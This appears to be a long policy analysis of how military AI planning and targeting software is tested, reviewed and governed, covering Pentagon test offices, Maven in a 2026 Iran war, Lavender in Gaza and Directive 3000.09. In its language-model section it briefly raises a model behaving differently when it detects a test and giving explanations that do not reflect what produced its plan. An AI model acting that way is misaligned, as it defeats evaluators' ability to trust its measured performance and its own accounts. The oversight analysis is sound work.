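The Defense Science Board suggested using a second processor, alongside the one that runs the system, as the "black box" it had asked about. The Navy's Aegis combat system has this arrangement. The second processor can record the inputs and the sequence of decisions, and show operators what a new function would do before the main system adopts it.

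A trail like this gives a commander reason for more trust only if someone uses it. For the crossing program, the trail would have to include the reports available at the time, the software version, the plans offered, the changes officers made and the plan they chose. Investigators could then rerun the decision with one input changed, and auditors could score past recommendations as extra trials.

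Suppose the log contains 200 plans that the brigade carried out without breaching limits and 40 that officers rejected. The 200 alone would give an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the breach rate, but officers probably rejected the worst plans, so that bound applies to the program and the officers' review together. To estimate the breach rate of the program by itself, auditors would have to score the 40 rejected plans as well.

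### American military testing in 2025 and 2026

Several offices share responsibility for testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests, which the armed services' own test agencies plan and run. An office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering handles developmental testing, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on AI. The Pentagon placed this officer under the same under secretary in August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The under secretary's organisation also includes a team that can waive testing requirements not set by law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. DOT&E is outside this chain, which makes its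 independence more valuable.

Official guidance has moved towards what the Board wanted. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) that September. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* acknowledges that the complexity of AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". Practice has been slower to change. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO found the department's test policies did not fully reflect leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles, both of which the Board had asked for nine years before. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

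The largest gap concerns the kinds of AI most relevant to planning. As issued in December 2024, the Department of Defense manual did not apply to generative AI, which includes the language models that now draft plans in ordinary language, or to reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaGo and Cain's proposed adviser. The manual is to be updated when test procedures for them mature. Testers can still follow its precautions for these systems, but it did not require them to.

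DOT&E has also lost much of its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that he expected to save $300 million a year by removing what he called redundant functions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancellations.

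Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They thought this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to work under a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. These employees have an interest in the size of their office. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* also points out that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case. That is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will document fewer faults.

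The office that oversees responsible use of AI is smaller still. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. That month, officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI. The services do most of the detailed work of testing these, but the office's three staff have little capacity to check how well the services do it.

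Testers now have less time. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires suppliers to make their latest models deployable within 30 days of public release, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers of frontier models cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 models a year to evaluate. Kane and Chaudhry add that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it.

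### Language models

If testers keep a language model's version, instructions and connected databases fixed, they can measure how often its crossing plans break a load limit, invent a unit or cite a patrol report that does not exist. But these rates vary greatly with the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models fabricated answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Models have improved since, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the width of the range is still a good reason to distrust any single error rate for a language model.

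A model may also answer the same question differently when an officer rewords it or asks it again. Suppose testers write 60 crossing problems and put each to the model in five wordings. If it fails ten of the 300 runs, the error rate is 3.3 per cent, but how the failures are distributed matters more. If the model failed two problems in every wording, that would mean it cannot handle two types of situation. Failing ten problems in one wording each would mean that it is sensitive to phrasing, which a standard form for requests might reduce. If it passed all 300 runs, the upper bound on the error rate would be between 1 and 5 per cent, because five wordings of a problem are not five independent trials.

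Testers cannot try everything an officer might type, and they have no obvious population of requests from which to draw a random sample. They can sample requests that staffs made in past exercises, which is reasonable as long as staffs keep using the program in the same way. Even the results of those tests would be weaker evidence if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

A language model generates an explanation of its plan the same way it generates any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the plan. Storing the explanation in an audit trail therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate record of what produced the plan.

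Testers can check some explanations by experiment. If a model's stated reason for recommending the northern bridge is that the guns have moved, they can put the guns back in the data and run the model again several times. If it still recommends the northern bridge every time, the stated reason was not decisive. If it switches to the southern bridge, the guns did matter, though the explanation may have omitted other influences. An auditor can therefore use this test to reject false explanations, but not to certify that an explanation is complete.

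### Fielding early and learning in use

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that delay is also dangerous. In the speech that Air University reports, he said the Pentagon would now treat barriers such as test requirements as "operational risks". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the strategy's call for the department to "weaponize learning speed". While a brigade waits two years for a perfect planning system, its staff will plan by hand and make mistakes too.

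The Defense Science Board argued for fielding systems early because users find faults and possibilities that developers miss. It wanted the time from concept to first fielding to be the main measure of performance. As an example, it cited the rapid purchases of equipment to counter improvised bombs in recent wars. Developers and troops worked together, and feedback from the field, which no laboratory could have supplied in advance, helped them respond as the enemy changed tactics.

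But the Board combined early release with continuous testing, red teams and the ability to go back to an earlier version, so speed without those safeguards would be a different policy. Kane and Chaudhry, who supported removing many of the old barriers, argue that compressed evaluation may slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model whose failures nobody has mapped. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that cutting DOT&E could get weapons to troops faster, but warned that it could remove critical independent oversight.

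Learning in use also requires feedback, which varies greatly between tasks. A program that schedules fuel trucks receives data by morning on whether the fuel arrived, and a bad schedule usually causes a delay of a few hours. A program that recommends a crossing gets perhaps one result in a campaign, from an enemy who may be trying to mislead it, and a mistake can destroy a battalion. Early fielding with live learning therefore makes sense for the fuel trucks but is hard to defend for the crossing.

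For the crossing, the Army could run the program alongside a staff that plans by hand, and record the program's recommendations without acting on them. Testers would see how it performed with real data, weather and gaps in the reports, and could count how often its recommendations breached firm limits, at little risk to the troops. They would not learn how the enemy would have responded to the program's plan, or how officers under pressure would have used its advice.

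## Decision speed, rival forces and recent wars

Running a program alongside a human staff takes months, and people who want to field such programs sooner object that a rival may not wait. Their argument follows from Boyd's loop. If the enemy's software can find a brigade, choose a weapon and open fire within two minutes, a brigade that needs ten minutes to approve each response will keep reacting to a situation that has already changed. Each side then has a reason to remove the slowest step from its own loop, which is often human judgement.

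The strength of this argument depends on how much of the loop is spent deciding. Suppose the brigade takes ten minutes to choose the southern crossing and six hours to build the floating bridge. Cutting the choice to one minute shortens the operation by about 2 per cent. But suppose a rocket will land on the headquarters in forty seconds, the radar needs ten seconds to plot its path and an interceptor needs twenty to reach it. That leaves the commander ten seconds to decide, and the interceptor will arrive too late if the decision takes longer.

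### Work's exception for defence

Robert Work held that only people should decide to use lethal force, but he made exceptions where people would be too slow. In his December 2015 speech, he justified Iron Dome's automatic decisions by the shrinking time available to engage an incoming missile. He made the same exception for cyber defence, where an operator working at human speed cannot keep up with a determined attack.

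Iron Dome is an unusually easy case for automated defence because its interceptors aim at rockets, which have no crew and whose paths are much easier to forecast than an enemy's intentions. Automated defence becomes much harder when friendly aircraft share the sky with missiles, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show.

The word "defence" can also be read broadly. If enemy guns shell the northern bridge, a machine that shoots down the shells fits Work's exception. A machine that fires back at the guns also protects the brigade, but the guns have crews and may stand next to a village. His exception for a force under attack would seem to allow the machine to fire back, while his rule about lethal force would forbid it. The same problem arises in cyber defence. In CNAS's *Transcript from Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control* (2020), a panel discussion, Work called for autonomous systems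 that detect a cyberattack and fight back without human intervention. Such a system might block the attacker's traffic, which is plainly defensive, or disable a computer in another country, which is itself an attack.

### Decisions that are only hurried

One way to tell whether a decision needs a machine is to ask what sets the deadline. For a rocket, the deadline is set by its flight time. For a factory on a target list, headquarters can set its own schedule, since the factory will still be there tomorrow. A mobile missile launcher that may drive off in fifteen minutes falls in between, because an officer has time to check a picture but not to send a patrol.

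In some cases, AI speeds up only the delivery of information. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The crew still decides what to do about the threat, and has far longer to decide. This is probably the least controversial way of using AI to save time in the recent wars.

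Commanders can also decide some things beforehand, as with Massie's Patriot battery in a cleared zone, if they can foresee the situation well enough to write the rule.

### How volume shortens review

Speed and volume are different, but software tends to increase both. Suppose four officers review a program's recommendations and do nothing else.

| Recommendations per hour | Time for each, with four reviewers | Reviewers needed to give each four minutes |
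|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 minutes | 4 |
| 300 | 48 seconds | 20 |
| 1,000 | 14 seconds | 67 |

An officer who has four minutes to review a recommendation can open the report behind it and compare two satellite images, but with only 48 seconds can do little more than check that the coordinates match the picture.

Missed errors can therefore grow faster than the volume of recommendations. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have four minutes for each recommendation but 30 per cent when they have 48 seconds. At 60 recommendations an hour, three are wrong and reviewers miss 0.6 on average. At 300 an hour, 15 are wrong and reviewers miss 10.5 on average. Volume has risen fivefold and missed errors more than seventeenfold. The catch rates are invented, but missed errors will grow faster than volume whenever hurried reviewers catch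 a smaller share of them.

A headquarters can protect time for important reviews by sorting the recommendations first. If 270 of the 300 are routine changes to fuel schedules and take 20 seconds each, they use 90 of the four officers' 240 minutes. That leaves five minutes for each of the other 30. But whoever sorts them is making a value judgement, and a strike mistakenly sorted as routine will get only 20 seconds of review.

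Rates like these have been an explicit American goal. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, spent several years trying out the Maven Smart System, the targeting and planning software that grew out of Project Maven. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the "ultimate goal" from a CSET report, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which was for the system and its soldiers to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. CSET reports in a later study that the corps did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If all 20 spent the full hour reviewing 1,000 decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

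Many of the thousand decisions would presumably be small, such as matching a munition to a target. The old process was manual, inefficient and open to error at every handover. However, a smaller team has fewer people who might recognise a building.

General Cogbill, one of the corps's senior officers, gave the system a "C" in 2024 and warned that it could lead users to the wrong conclusion, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Every 90 days the corps tested the algorithms and asked whether they needed retooling. Observers watched the analysts as the software labelled objects. These checks are much closer to what the Defense Science Board wanted than a single approval would be, but they tested recognition of objects such as tanks, which is easier to score than the choice of a plan.

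### Maven in the Iran war

The largest test of such software in war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven, used by the American side, combined radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action with routes and munitions. An officer could go from target to plan to strike order by clicking on a single screen. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Third Offset's demonstration projects had mostly helped analysts observe, whereas this system also drafted options for commanders.

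The published target counts are fairly consistent. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post for 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). In September the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put it at 13,000 in 38 days, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The average was about 42 targets an hour on the first day and 14 an hour over the 38 days.

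These are strike rates and don't measure how long anyone spent on a review. Officers could have examined many of the sites weeks earlier. If one person spent 30 minutes reviewing each of the first 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, which a large command could easily supply. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, the time they took or the share of recommendations they rejected. The rejection rate would be especially informative, although a very low one could mean either that the list was excellent or that the review was careless.

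Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, responded to worries about review in March by saying that AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His statement doesn't specify how long they would have for checking, which could be four minutes or four seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators' time for review was "exceedingly small", but O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which quotes him, gives no figure either.

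Accounts also differ on how much the language models inside Maven contributed. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents while Maven suggested targets and ranked options. According to C4ISRNET (2026), Stanley disclosed in a court statement that American forces had used xAI's Grok to help deliver over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days. But in the passage quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley credits Maven as a whole. The statement supported a motion to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so the government had a reason to stress the model's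 importance.

### Whether faster strikes brought victory

At first the campaign seemed to support the case for speed. After ten days, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. Cooper later said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days.

But the war did not end. O'Connor wrote in late November that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein argued that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

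This is a fair criticism of strategy, but the war is a poor test of the narrow form of the speed argument. American software was not competing against comparable Iranian software, and nobody knows how the campaign would have gone with a slower staff. Iranian launches may also have fallen because Iran chose to save missiles. The war is evidence against a looser belief, common in the Third Offset literature, that a higher tempo brings victory closer.

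On the CNAS panel, the former Pentagon official Chris Dougherty cited historical examples on both sides. In the Battle of France in 1940, German units moved far faster than a rigid French command could respond. The German offensives of early 1918 had much operational success but served no particular strategic end. Dougherty was discussing mission command, not software, but the 1918 example closely fits the Iran campaign.

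The software's advice also gets worse as the target list runs out, because fewer of the candidates it screens are real targets. If a commander keeps asking for the same number of new targets each day, more and more of them will be mistakes, even though the program has not changed.

Faster target selection has meanwhile moved the bottleneck to other parts of a campaign, such as supply. Stanley said in September that the department had underestimated how long wars last, and he asked whether its supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years. CSET found that the main obstacle to using AI for ammunition resupply and air planning was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, and better software would not fix that problem.

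### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156, including 120 children, to more than 170. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but that the government had not directly accepted blame or released its findings. By late November it still had not released them. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that the first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence.

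The accounts broadly agree that American records wrongly showed the site as military. They disagree about the software:

- According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime".
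- Albergotti's sources, mainly former military officials, blame the people who build target lists over many years. On their account, the compound was a deliberate target, selected long in advance, and reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.
- The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems did not communicate with each other.

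These accounts can be reconciled. People made the original mistake, and software may then have passed it on quickly. If so, removing the software would have left the mistake in the records. A longer review might also have missed it, because reviewers who consult the same outdated database as the program will agree with it however long they take. To catch the error, someone had to consult other existing evidence, such as the 2019 note, older satellite photographs or a list of local businesses.

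Albergotti concludes that an AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can search far more information than a human team. That is plausible for a system designed to look for schools. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and an AI that copies existing practice will repeat those assumptions faster.

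The strike was not urgent, since the building had been in the records for years and would still have been there the next day. The deadline came from the plan to hit about 1,000 targets at once. The unreleased investigation would have to show whether that plan left reviewers too little time.

Changes in policy are another possible cause. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The administration also broadened the categories of targets and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Because the software and these changes arrived together, a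 rise in errors alone would not be enough to tell which was responsible.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's first years for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when American forces introduced AI to their targeting, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The same difficulty arises here, because Washington had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and the increase may have had little to do with Maven. The finding is more useful for testing the claim that such tools make war more precise.

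Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. If so, the command now wants software to slow some strikes as well as speed them up.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel used such software on a large scale before the United States did. The Washington Institute names two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that combine intelligence and recommend targets. Gospel mainly proposes buildings, while Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants.

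The most detailed account of Lavender comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which in April 2024 cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

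At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, and checking whether a target is male would catch very few of them. The army often struck these men at home, so flight times and brief opportunities to strike do not explain why the checks were so quick.

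The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its databases were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful. The testimony is anonymous and the 20-second figure comes from one officer, so neither shows what was typical across the whole war. The two sides disagree less about what the software did than about whether analysts genuinely checked its output. Records of how long reviews took and how many names reviewers rejected would help to settle this in both Israel and the United States.

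Other recent operations are harder to assess. News organisations reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Central Command reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen. No public figures exist for volumes, review times or errors in either case.

### Work's hypothesis about authoritarian states

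Democracies might accept slower decisions more readily if they knew that their rivals would too, but in 2015 Work hypothesized that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His evidence was that Soviet planners had envisioned their "reconnaissance strike complex", a network linking sensors to long-range weapons, as completely automated. He also quoted Valery Gerasimov, the Russian chief of the general staff, who foresaw a robotic unit "capable of independently conducting military operations".

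Both pieces of evidence concern plans. The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could see how much its generals would have delegated, and Gerasimov was describing a unit that did not yet exist. Work's version of the hypothesis is also hard to refute. If rivals automated fully, he expected skilled American personnel to beat them. If they instead gave their own people more initiative, he thought this would make their forces more democratic and might also help the United States.

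The idea that China and Russia will readily replace people with AI is now common. In 2026 Task & Purpose, a military news site, stated in a picture caption that the two countries have "no qualms" about doing so. RUSI's *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from a British defence think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument. It holds that Britain and the United States trust their forces to adapt at the lowest level, and that rivals that suffer from corruption and censorship and promote people for loyalty will struggle to copy this even with the same technology. This argument concerns how well each side will use the machines and does not depend on anyone removing people from decisions.

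Chinese military writing gives some support to Work's premise. Since about 2015, official military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Leaders who doubt their officers' abilities in this way have an obvious reason to want software that helps them decide. On the CNAS panel, Work read out a definition of the Chinese concept of "intelligentized" operations that lists command decision-making among the things AI will change.

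But he added that Americans and Chinese saw the matter the same way and were starting from roughly the same position, which is hard to reconcile with a natural difference between political systems. Paul Scharre, who chaired the panel, thought the resemblance unsurprising because Chinese authors read and echo American ones. The only real difference he saw was in how much attention each side paid to command and control.

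Other Chinese writers are doubtful about machines. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI in 2024. Many of the writers questioned whether the armed forces had the data, networks and testing that such systems need, and some doubted that commanders could trust the output. The writers were defence specialists, so the review is not a survey of officers, and much of their doubt concerned technology that has since improved. The review is still direct evidence against the view that the Chinese armed forces have no qualms about AI.

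Dougherty described Chinese command as highly centralised, running from the Central Military Commission in Beijing down to tactical commanders. Centralising command is different from automating it. A leader who distrusts junior officers may welcome a machine that carries out orders exactly but, for the same reason, reject one that makes its own choices. This suggests a narrower hypothesis than Work's, that authoritarian forces automate the lower levels of command but leave important decisions to a few people at the top. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is consistent with the narrower hypothesis, but such a statement is easy to make and no inspector can verify it.

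Evidence on Russia comes mainly from its war in Ukraine. Russian forces have relied heavily on drones steered by a person, including some controlled through a fibre-optic cable so that jamming cannot cut the link. Both armies have also fitted some drones with automatic guidance for the last part of the flight. Since Ukraine is a democracy and has made the same change, jamming explains this trend better than the type of government does. This evidence does not show how much Russian headquarters rely on software to choose a plan.

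The best-documented cases of software recommending thousands of targets come from the United States and Israel, perhaps partly because democracies have courts, reporters and officials who leak. The lack of comparable Chinese or Russian cases is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Still, the record so far does not prove that democracies automate less. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper.

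It also complicates the American claim to an advantage in mission command. Dougherty admitted that American forces had not really practised mission command over the previous 20 years. A system that shows every unit and target on one screen lets a senior commander direct details that subordinates used to decide. Work considered Britain's air defence in 1940 the best model of mission command inside a network. Its headquarters sent the squadrons a common picture and the commander's intent, and left the rest to them. Software could support either central control or mission command, and commanders choose which to use.

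### Escalation when both sides speed up

If each side believes the other will decide faster, both have a reason to act sooner. Work and Dougherty described Chinese doctrine as aiming to break up American networks, and Dougherty said that both China and Russia put great weight on preparing before a war begins. He wanted the United States to prepare earlier too, because a war would move too fast for it to get ready once the fighting had started. Each position makes sense alone, but together they mean that in a crisis each side may see the other's preparations as the start of an attack.

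Faster machines also leave less time to correct rules of response that make a conflict escalate, though speed need not itself cause escalation. Suppose two forces answer every attack with one 20 per cent larger. After ten exchanges the attacks are about six times as large as the first. If each exchange takes half an hour, that takes five hours, and the two governments have time to telephone each other. If each takes thirty seconds, it takes five minutes. If both sides instead answer with attacks 20 per cent smaller, the fighting dies down at either speed.

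False alarms become more dangerous for the same reason. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. An automatic response would not have included that judgement. The case is also slight evidence against Work's picture of Soviet thinking, since the Soviet Union had kept an officer between the sensor and the response where the stakes were highest.

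Recent evidence on whether machine speed causes escalation is thin. In a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues published for the RAND Corporation in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, but this was a single game with imagined weapons. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said in November 2026 that AI raises the risks of escalation and miscalculation, as O'Connor reports, but he was speaking for one side in a war. That war began with a political decision to attack, and no public evidence shows that software made it spread. It was also one-sided, so it could not show what happens when two fast systems face each other.

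Fast machines can also calm a crisis. A government whose defences stop most incoming rockets is under less pressure to retaliate at once, and a leader who receives a clear picture in two minutes instead of twenty has eighteen more minutes to think. This benefit depends on using the saved time for judgement. If the crossing program drafts in one minute what used to take the staff two hours, the commander can send a second patrol to the northern bridge and still decide at the hour originally planned. But a commander who fears that the enemy has similar software will be tempted to cross two hours earlier.

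## Responsibility, command authority and officer training

By military custom, a commander who acts on a program's advice and loses a battalion must answer for the loss. Two ideas in *Closer Than You Think* made this responsibility less clear. Samuel White, its editor, suggested that keeping a person in control of each weapon might itself be dangerous, and James Mancillas wanted engineers to answer for the values they build into software.

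### White's objection and the text of Directive 3000.09

White wrote that requiring a human in the loop "may inadvertently induce vulnerability into the system". His concern is well founded for swarms, because an officer who took five seconds to approve each drone's attack would need about 14 hours for a swarm of 10,000. An enemy could also jam the radio link that carries the approvals.

White was referring to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. He said it required a "positive human interface" for all such weapons and prohibited autonomous lethal force against people. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is less strict than he described. It requires these weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of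 force. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this requirement comes from the 2012 version, so it was already in force when White wrote.

The directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that attack without a person's approval, so it cannot require a person to approve every attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, cites the official definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The defensive exemptions cover only materiel targets, so a weapon that selected people as targets would need review, but the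 directive's policy section does not ban it.

White may have mistaken this limit on the exemptions for a ban. The 2012 version is unlikely to have contained a ban that the 2023 revision removed, because an official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

The directive also suggests a way to command a swarm. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from an operator. A commander could check that civilians had left the far bank, then release 10,000 drones over four square kilometres of it for twenty minutes. The commander would exercise human judgement once, in advance, by setting limits similar to those Massie proposed for machines.

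White's objection is therefore sound, but it applies to a stricter rule than the Pentagon's. His warning that rivals would accept fewer limits has some support. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

### What the directive leaves open

The directive's more serious problem is that nobody has settled what "appropriate" means. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that likewise called it "a flexible term". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard more strictly, requiring that commanders and operators remain able to understand,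 intervene in and override a system. The directive's policy section requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but does not specify what happens when a drone loses its radio link.

This flexibility is useful before a battle but makes it harder to judge commanders' decisions afterwards. If one commander releases a swarm for twenty minutes and another for six hours, both can call their level of judgement appropriate. An investigator looking into civilian deaths would have no agreed standard to hold either of them to.

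The directive also does not cover most of the collaboration that the Third Offset writers discussed. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes the crossing program and, on a plain reading, software that only proposes targets for pilots to bomb. The directive may require two rounds of senior approval for a drone that picks out one tank by itself, but it requires none for a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day to busy officers.

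The directive's safeguards are meant to prevent "unintended engagements". The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". An officer who approves a strike on a school because the records call it a barracks intends to hit that building. The definition also covers unacceptable civilian harm, so it might still apply to that strike, but the safeguards are designed mainly for weapons that malfunction, not for bad advice that a person accepts.

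Under the Pentagon's general principles for AI, adopted in 2020, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but the principles do not specify who is responsible for each part.

### The attempts to change the rule in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI while respecting the chain of command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

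In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied personnel at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The new version did not yet exist, so his letter is evidence of critics' fears rather than of the Pentagon's plans.

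Congress might settle part of the question. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" into law. The draft partly defines the first phrase by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

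These requirements are much easier to check than the word "appropriate", and a defence secretary could not remove them by reissuing a directive. The draft is not an attempt to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from being used to choose nuclear targets. It would also rely on DOT&E to check that weapons work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

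### Who answers for a value written into software

Mancillas concluded that when people write a value judgement into a program's rules, "the engineers of the AI system" are responsible for it. The earlier example of the patrol report filter shows why this is appealing. If the threshold is 20 per cent, the program files away a report of bridge damage that it rates at 10 per cent, and tanks go onto a weak bridge. It would be unfair to blame the commander, who never saw the report, for ignoring it.

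However, it is hard to put all the blame on the engineers. They may have chosen 20 per cent because users complained about false alarms, and they had no authority to risk a tank crew's lives. If they work for a contractor, they are also outside the chain of command.

The directive does not support Mancillas's view either, at least for weapons. It requires the people who authorise, direct or operate them to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. For planning software, it would be better for an officer with authority over the lives at stake to adopt the threshold in their own name before units use the program. The engineers would answer for whether the program applied the threshold correctly. The commander, who would know the threshold and could change it, would answer for relying on the program that night.

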